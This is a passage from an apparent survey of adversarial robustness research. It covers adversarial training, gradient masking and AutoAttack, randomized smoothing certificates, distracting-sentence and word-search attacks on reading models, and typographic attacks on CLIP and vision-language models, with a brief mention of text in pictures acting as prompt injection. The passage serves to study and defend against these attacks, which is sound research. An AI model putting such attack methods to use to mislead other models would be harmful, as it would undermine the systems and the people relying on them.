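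Fragile cues and a shortage of space can each make a network vulnerable without the other. The classifier with two measurements had plenty of room for both but was still vulnerable, because one of its useful measurements was fragile. In the artificial task by Stevinson and colleagues, the control experiment showed that the data contained no fragile cues, and the shortage of space alone created the vulnerability. A real network may have both problems. Gorton and Lewis even suggest that the attacks used to make the mislabelled pictures activate overlapping combinations of genuinely useful features, which would explain why a new network can learn from those pictures.

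Transfer is consistent with both explanations, because networks could share fragile patterns from the data or similar arrangements of features. The method Crawford and colleagues used to identify bugs has the same problem. It treats whatever other copies of a network react to as a feature of the data, but those copies may react alike because they store their features in similar ways. Conversely, when the data in the artificial task were uncorrelated, 95% of attacks failed to transfer. The method would probably count many of those attacks as bugs, even though superposition caused them.

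Giving a network more room for the same features would help distinguish the two main theories. If superposition is the main cause, the network should become more robust. If the main cause is instead fragile patterns in the data, the network would still learn them because they would still be useful. Stevinson and colleagues widened only the layer before the final scores. On CIFAR-10, once that layer had ten dimensions, the overlaps between its features predicted little about the attacks, but features in earlier layers could still have lacked space.

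## From 2017: training image models on worst-case changes

Engineers could try an obvious remedy without settling which explanation was right. They could attack a network while it trained and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this adversarial training in 2014, using their single-step attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) stated precisely what such training should achieve and used a stronger attack. The most robust image classifiers since then have used variations of this method.

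### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for internal numbers θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the largest loss an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, δ is any change that moves no pixel value by more than ε, and E is the average over the training distribution. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the defender trains the network to minimize the average of that maximum. A network with almost no loss on this objective would resist nearly every attack within the limit ε, including attacks not yet invented.

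For the linear dog classifier described earlier, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst change lowered the score s from 2 to −3.3, which raises the loss, log(1 + exp(−s)), from 0.13 to 3.3. Ordinary training would hardly adjust the weights for this picture, because a loss of 0.13 is already low. Adversarial training uses the loss of 3.3, so it pushes the weights strongly towards smaller values. If it could keep the score at 2 while cutting the average size of a weight from 0.005 to 0.001, the worst change would lower the score only to 0.95, and the classifier would still label the picture "dog".

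Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially the many-step attack that Kurakin and colleagues used, but with a random starting point. For CIFAR-10 they set ε to 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. One training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of pictures and add a random change of at most 8 to every pixel value.
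2. Compute how the loss depends on each pixel value, and move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, set it to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each value has moved seven times.
5. Compute the loss on the altered pictures with their original labels, and adjust θ to reduce it.

A pixel value of 100 might start at 103, then move to 105 and 107. The next move would take it to 109, so step 3 sets it to 108, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

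To check whether PGD was missing the worst change, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses for each picture were close together, with no outliers. This suggested, but did not prove, that other attacks using the gradient would not do much better.

The resulting CIFAR-10 network was far more robust than an ordinary one, but it still failed on about half of the attacked pictures:

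| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Pictures built to fool an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| Pictures built to fool another adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| Single-step attack on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD on the network itself, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD on the network itself, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The attack used in training has to be strong. Networks trained against large single-step changes learned to recognise those particular changes and had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every picture, even though ordinary training could make the same networks accurate.

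### Defences that hid the gradient

Other researchers proposed defences that seemed to stop PGD with much less computation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all of which were supposed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the errors it would have led to. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, without exceeding the budgets that the defences' inventors had chosen.

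Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network processes the picture. A very small change to a pixel usually doesn't affect the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But 47 rounds to 32 and 49 rounds to 64, so a change of 2 can become a change of 32. An attacker can apply the rounding when computing the network's answer but ignore it when computing the gradient. This gradient is approximate, but over many steps it is good enough to find errors.

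Some defences changed the picture at random before classifying it, which made each gradient unreliable, so Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random changes. Other defences passed the picture through a long series of repeated computations, which made the gradient vanishingly small or enormous. For these, Athalye and colleagues reformulated the attack to avoid computing the gradient through the whole series. When used without adversarial training, four of the seven defences had 0% accuracy under the new attacks. The network from Mądry and colleagues, which did not mask its gradient, kept 47% accuracy.

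Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of masking. Without masking, a many-step attack should do better than a single-step one, and an attack that uses the gradient should do better than one that doesn't. With no limit on the change, every attack should succeed, because an attacker who can move each pixel by half the brightness range can turn any picture uniformly grey.

Masking can also happen by accident. When a network's confidence in the correct answer is almost exactly 100%, the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. Multiplying all the class scores by 1,000 has this effect without changing any answers. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. An attack using the usual loss left its accuracy at 79.7%, but a broader set of attacks reduced it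 to 40.2%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers had usually tested their own defences with attacks they had tuned themselves, so their results were hard to compare. Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two of them are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a variant of

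−(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 still gives −0.5, so very large scores can't hide the network's gradient. The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and needs only the network's output scores. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the network still classifies it correctly after all four attacks.

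Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. One network fell from 64.25% to zero, and another from 31.4% to zero. PGD with the usual loss left the second network's accuracy at 89.5%, so a researcher who used only that attack would have thought the network very robust. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

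RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare defences. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and listed each one's AutoAttack result alongside the best known estimate of its robust accuracy. The two figures can differ because an attack gives only an upper limit on a defence's robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower that limit. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test.

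### Larger networks and more data

By 2024 ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, but the best robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was only 71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether larger networks and more training data could close the gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million internal numbers on up to 100 million artificial pictures from image generators. They then described the loss under attack with a formula, which for ideal training pictures is

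L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same.

Bartoldson and colleagues used their formulas to choose efficient sizes for new networks. The best one trained on 500 million samples and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. They also used the formulas to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. That is about a billion times the computation of their largest runs, so the predicted limit is much less certain than the accuracy they measured.

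Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether people could classify the 2,629 altered test pictures that the network had misclassified. Three members of the team labelled these pictures and got about 64% right on average, roughly 25 percentage points less than on the unaltered versions. If they had got all the other altered pictures right, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the class on their label. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network.

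The 727 invalid pictures don't meet the definition of an adversarial example, so they should not count as the network's failures. Without them, its robust accuracy is 79.49%. The human figures come from three members of the research team, and the pictures were built to fool one network, so the close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. But the invalid pictures show that a budget of 8/255, which is meant to preserve a picture's meaning, doesn't always do so at CIFAR-10's low resolution.

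Progress since then has been small. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed RobustBench entries up to 2024, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model among them reached 75.28%, 1.6 points more.

More data also helps standard models with changes that people can see, but slowly. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They used six kinds of change, including coloured masks, the damage in ImageNet-C and artistic versions of objects. On average, the share of correctly classified pictures that a change turned into errors followed

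share = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training pictures)

which falls from about 36% at 1.2 million pictures to 23% at 22 billion. Even this may overstate the benefit of data, because the models with more data also tended to be larger. The choice of pictures mattered too. A model called DINOv2, trained on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest share, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many pictures from the web did almost as well, but no better.

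### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Like the classifier with two measurements, real networks lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures when they are trained to resist attack. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained got 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training.

In July 2026 Bunzel measured this loss for 186 robust models in RobustBench. He compared each one with the best ordinary model and with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The table gives the average losses in percentage points.

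| Pictures and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against a similar design | Loss against the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, overall length 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

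Comparing a robust model with an ordinary one of similar design better measures the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have more powerful designs. Bunzel found an ordinary model of exactly the same design for only about half of the robust models, and for those the average loss ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points. He took the ordinary accuracies from published sources, so differences in training methods may account for part of the gap. The newest robust models lose less than these averages suggest. The model with a robust accuracy of 75.28% gets 93.6% of ordinary pictures right, 5.9 points less than the best ordinary model.

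### Whether robustness carries over to other changes

A network trained against one set of changes may still fail on others. Most adversarial training limits how much each pixel value can change, which researchers call an ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the overall length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Each budget allows some changes that the other doesn't. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, all of them can change by that amount, which gives an overall length of 1.74, far above an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But that ℓ2 budget allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

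Athalye and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. Mądry and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained MNIST network did keep quite good accuracy against ℓ2 changes large enough to confuse people, but they tested this with PGD, a gradient attack. Croce and Hein later found that Square Attack, which doesn't use the gradient, caused more errors on the MNIST network than their gradient attacks did. This is a sign of masking, so the ℓ2 result may be too favourable. The network's accuracy also dropped sharply once ℓ∞ changes became slightly larger than the 0.3 budget used in training.

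Rotating a picture by a few degrees can move a sharp edge from one pixel to the next and turn a black pixel white. That change is far larger than 8/255, so the min-max objective doesn't cover it, nor does it cover heavy blur or snow. Training directly on these changes may not help much with related ones, as Alcorn and colleagues found with poses and Hendrycks and Dietterich noted for blur. Zimmerli and colleagues trained three networks with coloured geometric masks on half of the training pictures. The networks performed better on masks of other shapes, but not on masks in new colours.

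Robust networks also classify many unusual pictures differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each classified differently by two of four robust ImageNet networks. One network might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a container ship. Ten people chose between the two classes for each picture. Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made with it, about the same as guessing. Participants agreed with the majority of the other participants at least 85% of the time.

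The four networks' agreement with people had to average 50%, because two networks that always disagree can't both match a person's choice. One of them could still have done much better than the others, but none did. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network's answers only close to natural pictures, and many of their pictures were far from any natural one.

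### Randomized smoothing

AutoAttack can miss errors, but a certificate proves that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved such a guarantee for a method that works with any classifier f. The method turns f into a new classifier, g, which adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on many noisy copies of the picture, and gives the most common answer.

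Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer of g then stays the same for every change with an overall length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the values below it. Suppose σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and f answers "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies and "dog" for 10%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28,

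R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof looks for the worst classifier that would still answer "cat" for 90% of the copies. An attacker's change δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction. The worst f would put all its "dog" answers on that side, beyond a flat border at right angles to δ. The probability of "cat" then falls to

Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/0.5)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t. This is 75% for a change of length 0.3 and reaches 50% at 0.64, where the answer can flip. No other classifier with the same 90% could do worse. The radius is also the largest that anyone can prove from these two probabilities alone.

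Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen high probability, such as 99.9%, and the sample size limits the radius. Even if f classifies all of 100,000 noisy copies as "cat", the lower limit on pA is only 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.9 when σ is 0.5.

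The noise also makes pictures harder to classify. These are the results for ImageNet, where certified accuracy is the share of pictures that g classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius:

| σ | Ordinary accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

The radius limits the overall length of a change, so it gives little protection against tiny changes to every pixel. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by one brightness step gives an overall length of 388/255, or 1.52, well outside the radius of 0.64. The change that made a model label a panda as a gibbon was about that large. Rotations and most visible damage are also outside the radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of the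 method that use other kinds of noise and can certify regions of other shapes.

A certificate also proves only that the answer stays the same within the radius, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes altered pictures certified for the wrong class, so that every picture within the radius gets the same wrong answer. Similarly, if f classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a fish photograph as "cat" and the rest as "dog", g will classify the fish as a cat, with the same certified radius of 0.64.

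## From 2017: why free text opens more ways to fail than images do

Adversarial training and certificates for images both rely on the assumption that a small enough change to a picture doesn't change its meaning. From 2017, researchers looked for similar failures in systems that process text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning. Text seems to give a model more ways to fail than pictures do, but this may not be because there are more possible texts than possible pictures.

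### Counting the inputs

For texts of ordinary length, that explanation is wrong. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible pictures is

256^150,528 ≈ 10^362,500

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of texts that are 1,000 tokens long is

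100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000

Each extra token adds 5 to the exponent, so texts outnumber pictures only when they are longer than about 72,500 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Many current language models accept inputs that long, but models also fail on single sentences.

These totals are a poor guide, because most of the pictures are random noise and most of the texts are gibberish. The number of inputs that call for different answers matters more. If every brightness value in a photograph can move by up to two steps in either direction, and none is close to black or white, there are 5^150,528, or about 10^105,000, possible pictures that a person would all describe in the same way. A far larger share of the possible changes to a text alter what it means, and a model has to respond to them correctly. For example, a sentence pattern with ten gaps and twenty sensible words for each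 gap produces about ten trillion sentences, and nearly all of them mean something different.

With free text, the input also sets the task. The animal classifier always performs the same task, but a language model may be asked to translate a paragraph, summarise it or find an error in it. The correct output then depends on a few words outside the paragraph, so a model can misinterpret the request as well as the paragraph.

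An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so one with three classes can give only two wrong answers on any picture. A system that answers questions by copying a passage from a 120-word paragraph can choose among 7,260 passages, and a system that writes its own sentences has no such limit. Confidence is also harder to interpret with free text. A model might divide its probability among "Prague", "It was Prague" and "He moved to Prague". Each answer then has a low probability, even if no other city gets any.

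Finally, no simple measure of distance between texts matches the difference in their meaning. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one word. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" contain the same words, while two paraphrases may share hardly any. The set of all texts within a few word changes of an original will include texts with other meanings and leave out many with the same meaning. Text therefore has no equivalent of the ε-ball, the set of images within a perturbation budget. A defender can list permitted changes, such as approved synonyms, and train or certify a model against those, but the model is then protected only against the listed changes.

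### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models on SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer to each question is a passage in the paragraph. The usual score for an answer is

F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model answers "Elway", P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Reported scores are averages multiplied by 100.

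Since paraphrasing a paragraph automatically without changing its meaning was difficult, Jia and Liang left the paragraph alone and added a sentence at the end. They built it in four steps:

1. Change some words of the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a false answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
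3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Pay people to correct the grammar and to reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

This produced up to five sentences per question, and the attack used the one that lowered the model's score most. Across 16 published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When Jia and Liang picked one of the sentences at random, without testing them on the model, the average still fell to about 47.

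People did much better. Their score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random added sentence and to 79.5 with the most damaging one. Much of the larger drop came from ordinary mistakes, which scoring the worst of several attempts is likely to pick up. When people answered wrongly, they took their answer from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

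SQuAD's format helps explain the result. Every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a model could often do well by finding the passage that shared the most words with the question. Jia and Liang found that the attack failed more often against one model when the paragraph repeated part of the question word for word. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes a later version, SQuAD2.0, which added questions with no answer in the paragraph.

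The image classifier was too sensitive and changed its answer about the panda picture when the meaning stayed the same. The reading models had almost the opposite problem. They were too stable, in Jia and Liang's terms, because they treated two sentences with different meanings as the same. A defence that makes a model's output change less would help with the panda but could make this problem worse.

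### Typing errors

Text models can also be too sensitive. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) added spelling errors to transcripts of talks and had three systems translate them into English. They scored the results from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

The translation system Nematus scored 34.2 on clean German text. When the researchers swapped two neighbouring letters inside every word of at least four letters, it scored 3.4. They also collected real mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history and from language learners, and used them to replace the correct words wherever they could, which changed about 40% of the German words. Nematus scored 10.7 on that text. Google Translate fell from 38.7 to 18.6 on the same kind of text, and running Google's spell checker first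 raised its score only to 25.0.

These are high levels of noise, so the scores don't measure the effect of a single typing error. But people can read text this badly scrambled. A German speaker seeing the test sentence for the first time translated it without trouble. The sentence was about a Cambridge study of letter order, but one system's translation mentioned "crude oil" and "recycling".

Training on errors helped mainly with errors of the same kind. Belinkov and Bisk built a French system that averaged the letters of each word, so that their order made no difference, and trained it on different texts. These are its BLEU scores:

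| Training text | Scrambled letters | Keyboard slips | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.3 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| With keyboard slips | 31.9 | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| With real mistakes | 26.9 | 5.3 | 27.5 |

A model with a different design, trained on a mixture of errors, coped with every kind of error in the mixture. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that training on artificial errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to real mistakes. The same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a separate test of noisy text.

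### Shared words mistaken for shared meaning

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for one shortcut in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by checking that every word in the second sentence appears in the first, but the same check wrongly accepts that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge".

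The shortcut works well on MNLI, a standard training collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. It gives the right answer for 2,158 of the 2,419 pairs to which it applies, or 89%. The other 261 may do little to keep a model from learning the shortcut, because in 133 of them only the first sentence contains a negation, and a model could handle those by learning a second shortcut about the word "not".

McCoy and colleagues wrote sentence patterns that produced 30,000 new pairs, a set called HANS. The shortcut, or a narrower version of it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models trained on MNLI did almost perfectly on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where guessing would have given 50%. BERT, the best known of the four, had learned from a huge amount of text before it was trained on MNLI, and it scored 84.1% on MNLI itself.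 On HANS, it failed on every pair in which the subject and object had changed places.

People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Paid online workers were right 76% of the time, with about the same accuracy on both halves, so the shortcut doesn't explain their mistakes. Three language specialists averaged 97%.

BERT probably represented the difference between subject and object, since it had done well on grammar tests that require it. McCoy and colleagues therefore blamed the training data more than the model's design. When they added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training set, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose slightly to 84.4%. But when they left some sentence types out of the additions, the results were uneven, and BERT apparently learned a new shortcut. It got 0% on passive sentences that imply the second sentence, probably because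 none of the added passive sentences did.

### Behavioural tests of commercial systems

HANS targets one kind of mistake in one task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed CheckList, a general method borrowed from software testing. A tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. The first uses simple sentences with known answers. The second makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another. The third makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make its rating more positive. The second and third kinds need no labelled data, because the tester only compares outputs before and after the change. They also don't need a measure of distance between texts, because the tester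 decides what each change should do.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to systems that rate text as positive, negative or neutral. They tested paid services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with two research models, BERT and the similar RoBERTa. The research models were 92.7% and 94.8% accurate on an ordinary test. The table gives the percentage of cases each system failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
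|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentence with a positive or negative adjective | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Short neutral sentence | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Place name replaced | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Negative expectation denied at the end | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Praise denied, with an aside in the middle | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

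An example of a denied expectation is "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The high failure rates come from sentences generated from a few patterns, so one weakness can cause nearly every failure in a given row. These rates don't mean the services misjudged most real reviews. The single swapped letter did far less harm here than the heavy scrambling did in translation.

BERT and RoBERTa failed on neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian" because their training examples were all either positive or negative, the same problem that the fish picture illustrates. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of positive sentiment was between one third and two thirds, but the models seldom gave a probability in that range.

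Models with similar test scores could again behave very differently. BERT was 91.1% accurate at recognising duplicate questions, and RoBERTa was 91.3% accurate. But when one question in a pair was about someone's life before becoming an agent and the other was about their life afterwards, BERT wrongly labelled every pair a duplicate, while RoBERTa made no mistakes.

### Searching through words

HANS and CheckList rely on people to think of the weakness. Finding one by computer is harder in text than in images, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter but there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker with full knowledge of the model can compute a gradient for those numbers. But a small step along the gradient usually leads to a list that belongs to no token. The attacker can still use the gradient to choose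 which tokens to try, but must then test them.

Jia and Liang's second attack shows how much computation such a search takes. It adds ten words to a paragraph, and they don't have to make sense. With 1,000 common words to choose from, there are 10^30 possible sequences, so the search starts with a random one and improves it one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that most reduces the model's expected score. For a ten-word question, one pass over the ten positions takes 300 trials. With several passes and restarts, the search could need thousands of queries for one paragraph, whereas the fast gradient sign method needs one gradient. The search also needs the model's probabilities, because swapping one word often leaves the final answer unchanged, and the answer alone then wouldn't show whether the swap helped.

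The search was slow, but it cut the average F1 score of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. Even when the researchers did not deliberately include words from the question in the search, the average fell to 46.1.

The meaningless sequences transferred to other models less well than the grammatical sentences did. Sequences built for one model reduced that model's score to between 2.7 and 11.7, but other models still scored between 25.0 and 60.9. Other models scored between 31.6 and 40.3 on grammatical sentences chosen to fool one model. The reading models apparently shared a tendency to match words, while many of the meaningless sequences exploited quirks of one model.

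Discrete input does not really protect a model, because it only makes errors harder for a gradient search to find, as rounding pixel values did. It also makes adversarial training harder, because the thousands of queries needed per paragraph took too much computation, while seven gradient steps per picture are practical.

Jia and Liang therefore generated one distracting sentence per training example in advance, without having people correct the grammar. A model trained with these sentences scored 70.4 under the original attack, compared with 34.8 for a model trained without them. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the ordinary one 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers.

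### Words on objects

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker could use words against an image model too. The model, CLIP, was trained on pictures and their captions, and it learned to recognise written words inside pictures. Some of its units respond to the same idea in different forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$".

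A written word can therefore have much the same effect on CLIP as the object it names. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that the researchers stuck handwritten labels on household objects, and CLIP classified an apple with a note reading "iPod" as an iPod. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* notes that this attack needs only pen and paper. The attacker doesn't need a gradient or any access to the model, and the change is plainly visible, so a perturbation budget is irrelevant.

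To measure how often such typographic attacks work, Goh and colleagues printed a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, covering 7% to 8% of the pixels. They used a version of CLIP fitted to ImageNet's classes, which classified 74.2% of the unaltered pictures correctly. The word "trash" made the model classify 95.4% of the pictures as "waste container", "shark" made it classify 62.2% as "great white shark", and "$$$" made it classify 36.4% as "piggy bank". The team had selected words that worked well, so these rates don't apply to words in general.

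CLIP also had the older weakness to small pixel changes. *Pixels still beat text* tested both these changes and handwritten class names on CIFAR-10 pictures, and found that the pixel changes could very easily alter CLIP's answer.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ordinary photographs instead of printed overlays. Nine people photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, producing 1,162 pictures of 660 kinds of object. The researchers then digitally covered the writing to make a matching set with blank notes. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would be right half the time.

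| Model | Blank note | Word on the note |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L-14, OpenAI) | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The two LLaVA models use the same vision encoder, a version of CLIP that scored only 33.9% on the pictures with words. The one with the larger language model did much better, so the encoder's output must still have contained information about the real object. Training data also mattered. Copies of one CLIP design trained on different collections scored between 68% and 92% on those pictures.

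Offering the written word as one of only two answers probably makes the attack easier. The newest models in the table date from mid-2025, but work from 2026 still reports trouble with text in pictures. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that vision-language models read only one of two layers of text when both are legible. *QuISE* (2026) reports that models generally tend to treat text in a picture as evidence about what the picture shows, and that they can also follow such text as an instruction, which is a form of prompt injection.

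Models that control robots can also rely on word shortcuts. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that turn camera pictures and a spoken or written command into movements. When the researchers rearranged the objects so that familiar colours appeared in unfamiliar places, the word "red" sometimes triggered a learned downward movement wherever the red object was, much as overlapping words triggered the answer "implied" in the models tested on HANS.

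Engineers can't solve this by making a model ignore all writing in a scene, because some of it is meant to be read. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) describes a walking robot that uses a vision-language model to judge where it can safely step. The researchers edited photographs of warning signs to remove instructions such as "Do Not Walk on Path", leaving only "DANGER" or "WARNING". The model still interpreted the signs correctly, and navigation performance did not get substantially worse.

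## From 2020: language models whose answers change with wording or layout

Engineers trained each text system in the early experiments for a single task, so its inputs all had much the same form. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks without further training if a user described the task in the prompt, its input text. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, GPT-3's performance varied drastically with the phrasing of a prompt and the order of the examples in it. Later models are still sensitive to such details, though in different ways.

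### How a prompt sets the task

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the tokens before it. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The model receives the instructions, examples and question as one sequence of tokens.

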